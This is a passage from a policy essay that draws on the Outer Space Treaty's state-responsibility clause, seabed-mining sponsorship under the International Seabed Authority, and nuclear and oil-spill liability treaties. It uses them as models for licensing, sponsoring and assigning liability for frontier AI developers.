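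The launch-based view works badly when a company buys a satellite already in orbit, because the company's state may have had no part in the launch. Jurisdiction seems the best test, since it makes a state responsible where it has the legal power to act. But several states often have jurisdiction, while the treaty refers to "the appropriate State" in the singular and gives no method for choosing it.

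### A Soviet clause for American companies

In June 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that all space activities be carried out "solely and exclusively by States", as recorded in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962). The United States wanted to leave room for private enterprise, although it did not expect much private activity soon. Even in satellite communications, the first commercial field, it set up a government-backed monopoly called Comsat. In December 1962 the American delegation proposed that a state be responsible for any launch from its territory, or with its assistance or permission.

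In the summer of 1963, Cleveland and Meeker advised the US Secretary of State, in *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, to send Moscow an American paper on space law. Parts of that paper went into the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963), adopted without a vote that December. Kolosov (1997), a Russian professor of international law, writes that most of the Soviet draft went into it too. The final text left out the Soviet draft's ban on private activity. The Soviet Union accepted companies in space as long as some state was responsible for them, a compromise that von der Dunk sums up as "private activity but public responsibility".

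The negotiators in 1966 took Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty almost word for word from the Soviet draft. The American draft had no equivalent, and the American delegate accepted the Soviet text after changing "bodies corporate" to "entities". Soviet lawyers thought each country could decide for itself whether to allow private space companies, but insisted that other governments should be able to deal with a state rather than with businessmen.

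The United States gave up little at the time because it had almost no private space industry to object. Some of the country's largest companies would lobby against a similar clause for AI.

### Automatic responsibility or a duty of oversight

Lawyers still disagree about what the responsibility clause does. Stotler (2025), in *Interpretation as Creation*, compares the two main readings.

Bin Cheng, whose view most space lawyers accept, read Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty as a special rule of attribution. He argued that, unlike the ordinary rules, it attributes all private space activity under a state's jurisdiction to that state. Many treaties oblige states to ensure that private actors comply, but Article VI also makes states responsible for the activities themselves. Cheng thought the clause would add nothing if "national activities" covered only conduct that was already attributable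 to the state.

Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, reads "national activities" as the state's own activities. The treaty's ban on "national appropriation" of the Moon refers to acts of states, and Article IX distinguishes a state's activities from those of its "nationals". Schmeichel also doubts that negotiators would have changed the ordinary attribution rules so radically in a treaty of general principles with so little discussion. On this reading those rules still apply, and the state's duty is to authorise and supervise private operators.

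Suppose a company with a valid licence secretly carries live microbes to Mars, breaking the treaty's rule against harmful contamination. The regulator inspected the spacecraft properly, but the company deceived it. On Cheng's reading, the state has broken the treaty because the company's act counts as the state's own. On Schmeichel's reading, the state probably has not, because it did what a careful supervisor would do. If the state had never required a licence, it would be in breach on either reading.

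Steven Bartz, who builds on Schmeichel's work, points out that the duty to assure conformity also applies only to "national activities", so purely private missions might escape the treaty's substantive rules. A reply on Völkerrechtsblog argues that the gap is small in practice, because a state cannot lawfully authorise what the treaty forbids it to do, and others can accuse it of poor supervision if it misses a violation.

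McDonald (2025), in *Democracy's Final Frontier*, accepts Cheng's reading but argues that a state cannot be responsible for something it could not have prevented. This exception would bring the two readings close together, but it is hard to reconcile with attribution, because a state does not normally escape responsibility for its own acts by showing that its officials were careful.

A less obvious drawback of Cheng's reading is that if a company's conduct counts as the state's, it may also count as state practice and help create customary law. The legal scholar M.J. Durkee calls this "attributed lawmaking", and Stotler considers it a reason to rethink Cheng's view. Under Cheng's reading, an AI developer that routinely released models without outside testing could help make that practice the accepted standard of care. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by stating that it attributes companies'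 conduct to states only to decide who is responsible for a breach.

### Launch, spectrum and mission licences

Congress has divided the supervision of private space operators by activity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' radio transmissions, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth. A company with an imaging satellite may need approval from all three agencies.

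Britain and France instead require a licence for space activities in general, including the mission itself. Laws this broad can cover too much, and critics of the British law complained that a bank might need a licence just to finance a satellite. McDonald treats Liechtenstein's space law as evidence that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty now reflects customary law, because Liechtenstein had not joined the treaty when the law took effect in January 2024.

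The American system has had trouble with missions that fit none of its categories, such as repairing satellites or mining asteroids. In 1999 the FAA did not approve a nuclear-powered space tug because no agency would have supervised it in orbit. In 2014 it encouraged Bigelow Aerospace to keep investing in a planned lunar habitat but withheld final approval. In 2016 it approved a lunar lander from Moon Express, partly because it could hold the company to the promises in its application. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising such missions.

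Stotler suggests that fear of international responsibility has slowed regulators. If so, a strict rule may delay useful projects as well as dangerous ones, especially when officials have no clear legal basis for approving a project.

### Does Article VI give American regulators any power?

Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, argues that the FAA cannot block a mission merely because nobody supervises it. Her main reason is that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is not self-executing, so American officials cannot enforce it against companies until Congress legislates. She reads the words "shall require" as calling for further action. She adds that what counts as authorisation, how often to inspect and which activities to cover are policy choices for Congress. She also notes that Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, did not include Article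 VI when he told the Senate which provisions were self-executing.

The reply is that the FAA also has statutory authority. If a payload needs no other licence, Congress lets the agency stop a launch that would jeopardise an American foreign policy interest, and the FAA considers compliance with Article VI when it reviews payloads. Paul Dembling, NASA's general counsel during the negotiations, also thought that Article VI would prohibit "strictly private, unregulated activity" in space. Montgomery answers that Dembling did not discuss whether the article is self-executing, and that authority over foreign policy does not let an agency make law.

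Montgomery is probably right that Article VI gives the FAA no power by itself. Her argument about the statute is weaker, because a launch that puts the United States in breach of a treaty plainly affects its foreign policy. She relies on *Medellín v. Texas*, but the President had no comparable statute in that case. Still, the power to stop a launch would not let the FAA supervise a lunar habitat for the next ten years.

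Her argument also leaves the United States' duty to other states in place, as she acknowledges by setting that question aside.

### Swarm Technologies

In December 2017 the FCC refused permission for four small satellites built by Swarm Technologies, an American company, because it feared they would be hard to track and could endanger other spacecraft. Swarm had them launched anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. It later agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty and accept closer oversight.

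According to McDonald, the United States would not have been responsible if Swarm had gone on to breach the treaty, because the government had done everything possible to prevent the launch. This seems generous, since the FCC had refused permission about a month before the launch and a tribunal might ask whether anyone had warned the Indian launch provider. The refusal would still be a good defence on Schmeichel's reading, but would not be enough on Cheng's.

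The penalty worked because Swarm was an American company that needed the FCC's approval for its future business, but it could not bring the satellites back. India could have stopped the launch from its own territory, for instance by asking for proof that the company's home regulator had approved the satellites.

### What an AI licence would cover

A launch is a convenient point for states to require authorisation because it is conspicuous and happens at one of a small number of sites, but AI development has no single equivalent point.

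Large training runs are hard to hide, but nobody knows at the start exactly what the model will be able to do. A training permit could therefore set conditions on security and testing, but could not establish that the finished model would be safe.

**Internal use.** A licence required only for public release would not have covered the break-ins of 2026. Developers should need a second permit before they give a capable model access to outside systems or test it without its safeguards.

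By the release stage, regulators can examine the actual model. Their decision matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights, because it cannot take them back.

The American experience in space suggests that legislators should not rely on a fixed list of licensed activities. They could instead require a permit for any use of a model above a capability threshold and exempt routine work. Developers would reasonably object to needing a new permit for every minor update, so one permit could cover updates that stayed within agreed test results.

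### Supervision after the weights are public

Continuing supervision is feasible when a developer keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet. Regulators can require the developer to keep records, report incidents and suspend dangerous features. A satellite operator is in a similar position because it can usually still send commands to its spacecraft.

Once a model's weights are public, people can run copies on their own computers and remove the safeguards. The developer cannot see what they do or switch the copies off. A regulator could still require the developer to investigate reported misuse and publish fixes, and could order hosting sites in the regulator's country to remove the files. None of these measures would affect copies already downloaded.

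The nearest parallel in space to releasing an open model is transferring a satellite to a foreign operator after launch. The launching state can lose control of the satellite but remain liable, under separate rules, for damage it causes. Von der Dunk suggests that the state should keep the satellite on its own registry, which preserves the state's jurisdiction. Registering an open model would help much less, because there could be thousands of copies in dozens of countries.

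A treaty that required full supervision of every copy would therefore amount to a ban on open release. A ban may be justified for a model that can break into hospital computer systems, but it would be excessive for one that mainly translates documents. Researchers and smaller countries also benefit from models they can run themselves. A better rule would focus supervision mainly on the decision to release a model. The regulator would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, and the state would be responsible for a careless approval but not for everything users later did with the model.

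### Which state is "appropriate"?

A developer might be incorporated in Delaware, employ researchers in London, train a model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi and sell access to customers in Brazil. The United States would have jurisdiction over the company, Britain over the staff and the United Arab Emirates over the data centre. Brazil could regulate sales on its territory but would have no direct control over training.

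In *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, Wedenig and Nelson (2024) argue that Article VI can be read as making the software developer's state responsible for AI that operates spacecraft, and that this state is usually in the best position to supervise development. Their reasoning supports making the United States responsible in this example, since it can impose conditions on the whole company wherever its engineers and chips are.

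But the home state may be unwilling to act, or the company may ignore it, as Swarm did. The United Arab Emirates should therefore have its own duty to refuse computing power for a training run that lacks a permit. Britain could require staff to report serious risks, and Brazil could bar unlicensed models from its market.

Space law also offers a way to choose a lead supervisor. When several states take part in a launch, they must agree which of them will register the object, and that state keeps jurisdiction and control over it. States could register each frontier model with one government before training begins. The treaty should make the developer's home state the default, because a free choice would let developers register wherever supervision was weakest. If the home state stayed outside the treaty, the state with the data centre could take its place. However, once the developer had moved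 the weights elsewhere, that state would have much less power over it.

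## Seabed mining companies under state sponsorship and international contract

Under space law, a private operator deals only with governments, but a company that wants to mine the deep seabed must also sign a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an international organisation that supervises the company and that the company can sue. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) created this system for the "Area", the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. It treats the Area's minerals as the common heritage of mankind, which the Authority manages on everyone's behalf. The Authority's members are the parties to the Convention, which do not include the United States.

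By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). These contracts allow surveys and equipment tests but not commercial mining. Members are still negotiating the rules for commercial mining.

### The sponsor and the contract

Under Article 153, a company can work in the Area only if it is a national of a member state, or if a member state or its nationals effectively control it. It also needs that state's sponsorship, which the government is free to refuse. Under Article 139 and Annex III, Article 4, the sponsoring state must ensure, within its own legal system, that the company complies with its contract and the Convention.

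*Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, 2011) describes sponsorship as a way to make companies comply with a treaty that binds only states. The company also has a contract directly with the International Seabed Authority. If it skipped a required environmental survey, the Authority could act against it under the contract, and the sponsoring state would have to use its own laws to make it comply.

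In return, the company gets the exclusive right to explore a defined area. The Authority can fine the company for a violation, but under Annex III, Article 18, it can suspend or end the contract only if the company commits "serious, persistent and wilful" violations despite warnings, or disobeys a final ruling.

### Who can sue whom

Disputes go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of eleven judges within the tribunal in Hamburg. Article 187 opens the Chamber to companies as well as states.

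| Parties | Example of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Two member states | One accuses the other of supervising its company badly |
| A member state and the Authority | The state argues that the Authority has exceeded its powers |
| A contractor and the Authority | They disagree about the contract, or one has harmed the other's interests |
| A sponsored applicant and the Authority | The Authority has refused the company a contract |

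A state that sponsors a mining company has a right to make statements when the company is a party to a case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest courts, so a ruling against a company can be enforced against its assets in any member state. But the Chamber cannot replace the International Seabed Authority's discretion with its own.

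People outside the system cannot use the Chamber against a mining company. If a mining company ruined a fishing company's catch, the fishing company would have to sue in a domestic court. Article 235 therefore requires states to ensure that their legal systems offer prompt and adequate compensation for marine pollution by companies under their jurisdiction.

### Nauru's question

In April 2008 Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML) applied for exploration contracts. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsored NORI, and Tonga sponsored TOML. A year later the companies asked the Authority to postpone its decision, and in March 2010 Nauru proposed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on what a sponsor might have to pay.

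Nauru explained that it lacked the money and technology to mine the seabed, so it had to work with private foreign companies. It had agreed to be a sponsor assuming it could protect itself against the costs of an accident. Without that protection, it warned, a developing state might face "losing more than it actually has". The Authority's Council replaced Nauru's detailed questions with three more general ones for the Chamber, about a sponsor's duties, its liability and the measures it must take.

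### What a sponsor has to do

The Chamber advised that a sponsor's duty to ensure compliance is one of due diligence, which requires "best possible efforts". The Convention does not attribute the company's conduct to the sponsor, so Nauru is safer than a state would be under Bin Cheng's reading of the Outer Space Treaty.

A sponsoring state must do more to oversee commercial mining than exploration, and must keep its rules under review as scientific knowledge changes. A state that sponsored a frontier AI developer on these terms could not rely on rules written for a much weaker model.

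Sponsors also have direct obligations, regardless of how the company behaves. They must help the Authority supervise contractors, and they must apply a precautionary approach, follow best environmental practices and make compensation available. They also have duties on environmental impact assessments and on financial guarantees for emergency orders.

The distinction affects when a sponsor is liable. A sponsor with good laws has a defence if its company causes damage by breaking the rules, but not if the sponsor itself has refused to help the Authority. In practice the two kinds of duty overlap. ITLOS noted that most of the direct obligations are worded as duties to ensure that a specific rule is followed.

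The precautionary approach came from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which is not binding. The Authority made the approach binding by including it in its regulations. An AI body could similarly make voluntary safety standards binding by writing them into its contracts.

The Chamber also held that a sponsor must have laws, regulations and administrative measures in force for as long as the contract lasts, and that a private agreement with the company is not enough. Other states may never see such an agreement and cannot enforce it. By this standard, the American government's voluntary reviews of frontier models would not make it an adequate sponsor.

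### When the sponsor was careful but the company cannot pay

A contractor must pay for all damage caused by its wrongful acts. The sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and a claimant can prove that this failure caused the damage.

Suppose NORI caused $500 million of damage and could pay only $50 million. If Nauru had good laws and enforced them properly, it would owe nothing, and the victims would bear the other $450 million. The result would be the same if Nauru had been careless but its carelessness had not caused the damage.

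Some governments argued that the sponsor should cover the shortfall. The Chamber replied that the Convention ruled this out and that customary law did not fill the gap. It suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. The draft mining rules include a compensation fund, but members have not adopted the rules.

The opinion gave Nauru much of the protection it wanted but left possible victims less protected. The same compromise would be harder to defend for AI, because a frontier model could do more damage than its developer could pay for, and the victims would have had no say in the contract. An AI body should at least collect money for a fund before letting developers start work.

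### Sponsors of convenience

The Convention gives developing countries some advantages, including access to reserved areas of the seabed. But the Chamber refused to hold them to a lower general standard when they supervise the companies they sponsor. It feared that companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter regulation, and warned against sponsors "of convenience". The precautionary approach is a partial exception, since its requirements depend on a state's scientific and technical capabilities. Otherwise the seabed rules are stricter on poor states than the general law of due diligence is.

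However, states with the same duties may not supervise companies equally well. Nauru has a small civil service and an interest in the income from mining. Both NORI and TOML now belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian business with far more money and expertise than the states that sponsor them. But a rule that excluded small states would leave most of the seabed to countries that could already afford to mine it.

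Under Annex III, if a company has the nationality of one state but another state or its nationals effectively control it, both states must sponsor it. If control depended on ownership, NORI might need Canada's sponsorship as well as Nauru's. It might also lose access to reserved areas, which the rules open to companies that a developing state both sponsors and effectively controls (International Seabed Authority, 2025). In practice, the Authority has generally accepted a state's legal power over a company registered there as sufficient control.

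An AI treaty should use a stricter sponsorship test, because a developer can register a subsidiary in a small state within days. It should also require sponsorship by the state from which managers direct the training and control the weights. If two states sponsor a seabed company, a claimant can demand the full amount owed from either. The same rule for AI would prevent the developer's real home state from leaving a small co-sponsor to pay.

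### The Metals Company turns to Washington

In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, but the deadline passed without agreement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The Metals Company soon announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission to mine, as described in EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

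The American government relies on a 1980 statute, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, and regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. Critics point out that Article 137 of the Convention forbids anyone to acquire rights to the Area's minerals outside the Authority's system, and many argue that this principle has become customary law. The United States has a fairly strong reply, because it never joined the Convention and has long objected to the mining rules. But Nauru, Tonga and Canada are parties to the Convention, so the American position does not release them from their duties under it.

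The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) decides on applications under the Act. It published the subsidiary's combined application for an exploration licence and a commercial permit in August 2026, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). Two conservation groups sued on 30 September over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from the subsidiary, complaining that the agency had not let the public see the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

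On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision on both the licence and the permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). Other companies are taking the same route. In June, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said its application had been found in "substantial compliance", according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

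A federal court halted some of the administration's Pacific mining plans in November because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life (Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026)). But the ruling followed an auction, which is how the government leases minerals in American waters, so it probably does not cover The Metals Company's application.

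### The Authority investigates, and its contractors sue

The Authority has no power over the American subsidiary, which is not one of its contractors, but it can question NORI and TOML. ITLOS's *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Council called for an inquiry into whether contractors were respecting the multilateral system. All 21 contractors replied that they knew of nothing that put them at risk of breaking their contracts. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission decided to look more closely at two of them.

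In March 2026 the Authority asked NORI whether it had helped anyone to appropriate part of the Area outside the Convention, acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights, or shared its exploration data with outsiders. The Authority was apparently concerned that the parent company might use its subsidiaries' data or mine their areas under an American permit. NORI asked what legal basis the questions had and what procedure the Commission would follow. The Commission's chair replied that she could not answer until its members had met. In June, NORI and TOML each sued the Authority, in the first contentious cases the Chamber had received.

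NORI wanted the judges to suspend the inquiry. They let it continue (Hong's *Before Exploitation Begins* (2026)), but on 18 July they unanimously ordered the Authority to respect due process and to give NORI relevant information about the procedure (Transnational Dispute Management's *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority* (2026)). The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the order as protection for its subsidiaries' rights. In its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, the Authority emphasised that the judges had not decided the merits.

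NORI's exploration contract was due to expire four days after the order, and the company had asked for another five years. The Council extended the contract at its July meeting but delayed the mining rules again, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. Refusing the extension before the inquiry had finished would have been hard to justify and would have ended much of the Authority's hold over NORI, though granting it looks weak because NORI's parent was seeking permission elsewhere.

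Neither sponsor had withdrawn by the time of the hearing. Nauru, which the court documents call Naoero, sent its vice-president to address the judges, although the Authority had asked them to wait until a later stage. After the extension, Nauru's government said it supported fair governance of the seabed (PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026)). Tonga and The Metals Company have announced an updated sponsorship agreement. Both governments are in an awkward position because they must help the Authority supervise companies from which they hope to earn money.

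### What an AI body could offer developers

NORI's request for an extension suggests that the company still values its contract with the Authority. An American permit gives exclusive rights mainly against other Americans. A Chinese company with a contract from the Authority could claim the same area, and the Convention's members would recognise its claim. Members must also refuse to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the Convention's system, which could put off investors and buyers.

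An AI body would have no natural equivalent, since developers do not need an internationally recognised right to a piece of territory. Its members would have to control something else that developers need:

- **Chips.** Members could apply Belfield's proposed chip restriction to individual developers, selling advanced chips only to those under contract. This would give the body the most power over training but would again depend on American support.
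- **Markets.** A single licence could let a developer sell its models in every member state, without a separate approval in each. This would be possible without the United States, but losing the licence would stop sales and not training.
- **Shared resources.** The body could offer publicly funded computing power or access to medical data. Small developers might accept strict conditions in return, while Google would have much less need to.

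Chip access is the best option if the main suppliers join, and market access is the most realistic if they do not.

The body's contract should be with the parent company and cover every subsidiary. The Authority's contracts are with two subsidiaries, NORI and TOML, so another part of the same group could apply to Washington while those two kept their contracts. An AI contract could provide that the whole group loses its licence if any company in it trains a large model without the body's approval.

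The body would also need to act faster than the Authority. Waiting for persistent and wilful violations makes little sense for a model that can break into other companies' systems during a single test. The contract should allow immediate suspension, with a quick appeal to judges. It should also specify how investigations work, because unclear procedures gave NORI grounds to sue before it had answered the Authority's questions.

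### If the United States stayed outside

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would then have no home state to sponsor them. Each could set up a subsidiary in, say, Ireland and ask the Irish government to sponsor it. Ireland could supervise the subsidiary's sales and customer data, but the parent would still train its models and keep its weights in the United States. The body could demand that the parent also sign and accept inspections. But the US government could forbid the company from admitting inspectors, or offer it a less strict US licence.

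Members could ban the sale or hosting of unlicensed models on their territory, much as the Convention denies recognition to minerals taken outside its system. This would work fairly well against models that companies sell access to online. Unlike ore, which has to go to a smelter, models with public weights can be copied by anyone, so a ban would do little about them.

Members might instead weaken the rules to persuade the United States to join, but a similar attempt did not work for the Convention. In 1994 governments rewrote its mining provisions, largely to meet objections from the United States and other industrial countries. The United States signed the new agreement but never ratified it or joined the Convention. Negotiators of an AI treaty could have such concessions take effect only once the United States had ratified.

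## Treaties that make the operator pay for cross-border damage

If a seabed mining company cannot pay for an accident and its sponsoring state was careful, the victims bear the rest of the loss. Treaties on nuclear power and oil shipping are meant to reduce such uncompensated losses by making the operator pay whether or not it was careless, and by adding insurance and a backup fund. Victims do not have to show that a government controlled the company or failed to supervise it. Governments and companies pledged in November 2026 to clarify liability for large cross-border damage, and these treaties are the most developed models they have for doing so.

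### Channelling and the rules that go with it

Channelling places all legal liability for an accident on one party, usually the operator, even if others contributed to it. If a faulty pump caused a leak at a French nuclear plant that contaminated a farm in Germany, the farmer would claim against the plant's operator and could not sue the pump's manufacturer. This gives the farmer an obvious defendant, but the manufacturer probably benefits more, because it avoids claims that could bankrupt it.

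WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from the nuclear transport industry, sets out the rules that usually accompany channelling.

| Rule | Effect | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The farmer must prove that the leak caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless | Victims |
| Exclusive liability | Nobody except the operator is liable, and victims cannot rely on ordinary negligence law instead | Suppliers |
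| Cap | The operator owes no more than a fixed sum | The operator and its insurers |
| Compulsory insurance | Victims can be paid even if the operator goes bankrupt | Victims |
| One competent court | One country's courts hear the claims, and other member states enforce their judgments | The operator, and victims whose own courts could not reach it |
| Backup fund | Public or industry money covers part of the loss above the operator's limit | Victims |

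The drafters of these rules wanted to compensate the public adequately without placing "an intolerable burden of liability" on a new industry, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy*.

### Nuclear power

The bargain began in the United States, where private companies hesitated to build reactors because a serious accident could cost more than they owned or could insure. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined private insurance with government support. Western European governments adopted the Paris Convention in 1960. The Vienna Convention of 1963 offered similar rules to countries worldwide, and it had 48 parties in January 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026).

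The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention when its Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, so farmers abroad had no claim under them. Governments then linked the two conventions through a joint protocol, and in 1997 they raised the minimum in the Vienna convention and adopted the Convention on Supplementary Compensation. Under the new convention, the state where the plant is located must ensure that at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR) are available. The SDR is a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth about $1.44 in mid-2026. If the damage exceeds that amount, the members contribute public money.

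The United States, Canada and India belong to the supplementary convention, and the United Kingdom joined on 1 January 2026. The UK government's *Notice of commencement* (2026) says membership will give investors and the nuclear supply chain more confidence. Twelve days later, the members agreed to exempt states without reactors from contributing to the shared fund, according to the European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment*.

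India's experience illustrates how much suppliers value channelling. Its 2010 liability law let a plant operator recover compensation from a supplier of defective equipment. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes this exposure as a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market. India removed that right in December 2025, though operators can still negotiate one by contract. The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) explains that the government must also cover the difference between an operator's cap and SDR 300 million.

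The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* criticises the change for letting suppliers avoid liability. The criticism has some merit, since a manufacturer that never pays for defects has less reason to prevent them. An operator could insist on a contractual right to recover its losses, but a supplier with few competitors could refuse.

### Dividing a €4 billion loss

Suppose the French leak causes €4 billion of damage, and all the victims live in countries that belong to both the Paris Convention and the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money. Under the minimum amounts given by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022), the loss would be divided as follows.

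| Who bears the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| The operator, through its insurance | €700 million |
| France | €500 million |
| All Brussels parties jointly, including France | €300 million |
| The victims | €2,500 million |

If everyone received the same share of their losses, a farmer who had lost €100,000 would get €37,500. The members contribute to the joint €300 million under a formula weighted 35 per cent to GDP and 65 per cent to nuclear capacity. A country with 10 per cent of the group's GDP and 40 per cent of its nuclear capacity would pay 29.5 per cent, or €88.5 million.

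A farmer in Ireland, which has no nuclear plants and belongs to neither convention, could claim from the operator's €700 million but not from the public money.

Some countries, including Germany, Switzerland and Japan, do not cap the operator's liability. Unlimited liability helps victims only to the extent that the operator has assets. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the plant's owner, Tepco, had unlimited liability but could pay compensation only because the Japanese government provided trillions of yen.

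### Oil tankers

The oil treaties divide the cost between shipowners and the companies that receive the oil. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit that rises with the ship's size. The limit is SDR 4.51 million for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, according to the IOPC Funds' *Claims Information Pack*, and SDR 89.77 million for one over 140,000 tons, according to the insurer Steamship Mutual.

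The 1992 Fund, which refineries and other oil importers finance, brings the total to SDR 203 million (about $290 million). An optional Supplementary Fund, which governments agreed on in 2003, raises it to SDR 750 million, or a little over $1 billion. The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 123 members of the 1992 Fund and 34 of the Supplementary Fund. The United States is only an observer and relies on its own oil pollution law.

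Before the Supplementary Fund existed, a large spill could exhaust the money available for compensation. The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,200 tonnes of oil. Spain's Supreme Court put the damage at €1,439 million, including €554 million for environmental and moral damage that the 1992 Fund does not cover. The shipowner's liability limit was €22.8 million, and the Fund brought the total available to €171.5 million. The IOPC Funds (2022) calculated that claimants in the Spanish case should receive 15.22 per cent of the amounts due to them. The Supreme Court also held that the owner had lost the right to limit its liability and that its insurer owed up to $1 billion, but collecting that money has required years of further litigation.

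The backup fund matters even more when nobody can find the owner. In February 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago with no insurance, and investigators have still not established who owned it. By the end of 2025 the 1992 Fund had paid nearly 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (about $6.5 million) in compensation. The Fund's members worry that they will face larger bills as more uninsured or sanctioned tankers carry oil. It is unfair that honest importers pay for shipowners who evade the rules, but without the fund, a fisherman in Tobago could be left with no compensation.

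The *Prestige* case also led to a dispute over whom channelling protects. The American Bureau of Shipping had inspected and certified the ship. When France and the 1992 Fund sued it for negligence, the Bureau replied that the 1992 convention protects those who perform services for a ship. The Fund argued that inspectors do not qualify (Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*). A French court ruled against France and the Fund in February 2025, and both have appealed, according to the IOPC Funds (2025). An AI treaty would have to settle the same question for the outside evaluators who test models. It should protect them from liability for ordinary mistakes, or few would take the work, but not from liability for recklessly approving a dangerous model.

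### Space: the state pays

Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state pays for damage even if a private company owns the spacecraft. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. Li (2025) explains in *Autonomizing Outer Space* that the state is liable without proof of fault for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. For damage to another spacecraft, the claimant must prove fault. The treaty sets no cap on compensation, but only states can claim under it, so a victim whose government will not act has to try a domestic court.

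By November 2024 governments had made only one formal claim under the Convention. The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up but claimed only its additional costs, C$6,041,174.70. In 1981 it accepted C$3 million. The *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), in JAXA's copy, contains no admission of liability and does not mention the Convention.

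Canada did not have to worry that the Soviet Union would go bankrupt, and did not need to investigate what had gone wrong with the satellite. But it had no easy way to get the full amount. It could have asked for a claims commission, but the award would have been binding only if both governments had agreed to be bound by it.

For AI, state liability would protect victims if a developer became insolvent, but American taxpayers would have to guarantee most of the industry. Li also questions whether a state should pay for damage caused by an AI-controlled spacecraft merely because it provided the launch site, and a country that only hosted a data centre could raise a similar objection. Public money would therefore work better as the last layer of compensation, as in the nuclear conventions, than as the first.

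### Treaties that stalled

Many liability treaties have never taken effect. The Council of Europe's Lugano Convention of 1993 covers dangerous activities in general, from chemical plants to work with genetically modified organisms. It imposes strict liability without a cap. It needs three ratifications to take effect, but although nine states signed it, none has ratified it. Industry and insurers disliked its breadth, and in 2004 the European Union adopted its own directive on environmental liability.

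The Basel Protocol of 1999 covers accidents during international shipments of hazardous waste. The exporter is usually liable until the disposal company takes over the waste. The protocol has about a dozen of the 20 ratifications it needs, mostly from developing countries. The wealthier countries that export waste have had little reason to accept new costs for their own companies.

The HNS Convention covers chemicals and other hazardous cargo at sea. It will provide up to SDR 250 million in compensation per accident, first from the shipowner and then from a fund that cargo importers finance. Governments adopted it in 1996 and revised it in 2010, but it will not enter into force until 29 November 2027, according to IMO's *HNS treaty to enter into force in 2027* (2026). The delay was partly because governments had to report how much of each kind of cargo their importers received, and the original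 rules on packaged goods made this very difficult. The convention had 13 member states by 30 June 2026 (HNS Convention, 2026).

A liability treaty should be easier to administer for frontier AI than for hazardous cargo, because there are few developers and their computing power can be measured. The politics would be harder, however. Channelling liability to reactor operators protected American manufacturers as suppliers, whereas channelling it to AI developers would put most of the cost on American companies. A cap on liability and a single set of rules might still appeal to developers that would otherwise face unlimited claims in dozens of countries. Chip makers and cloud companies would have the most reason to support the treaty, since it would protect them from all claims.

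### Choosing the operator

A data centre looks most like a nuclear plant because it is large and has a fixed location. But its operator often rents out computing power without knowing what a customer's model is doing. If the operator were the only party liable, the developer that trained a dangerous model would pay nothing.
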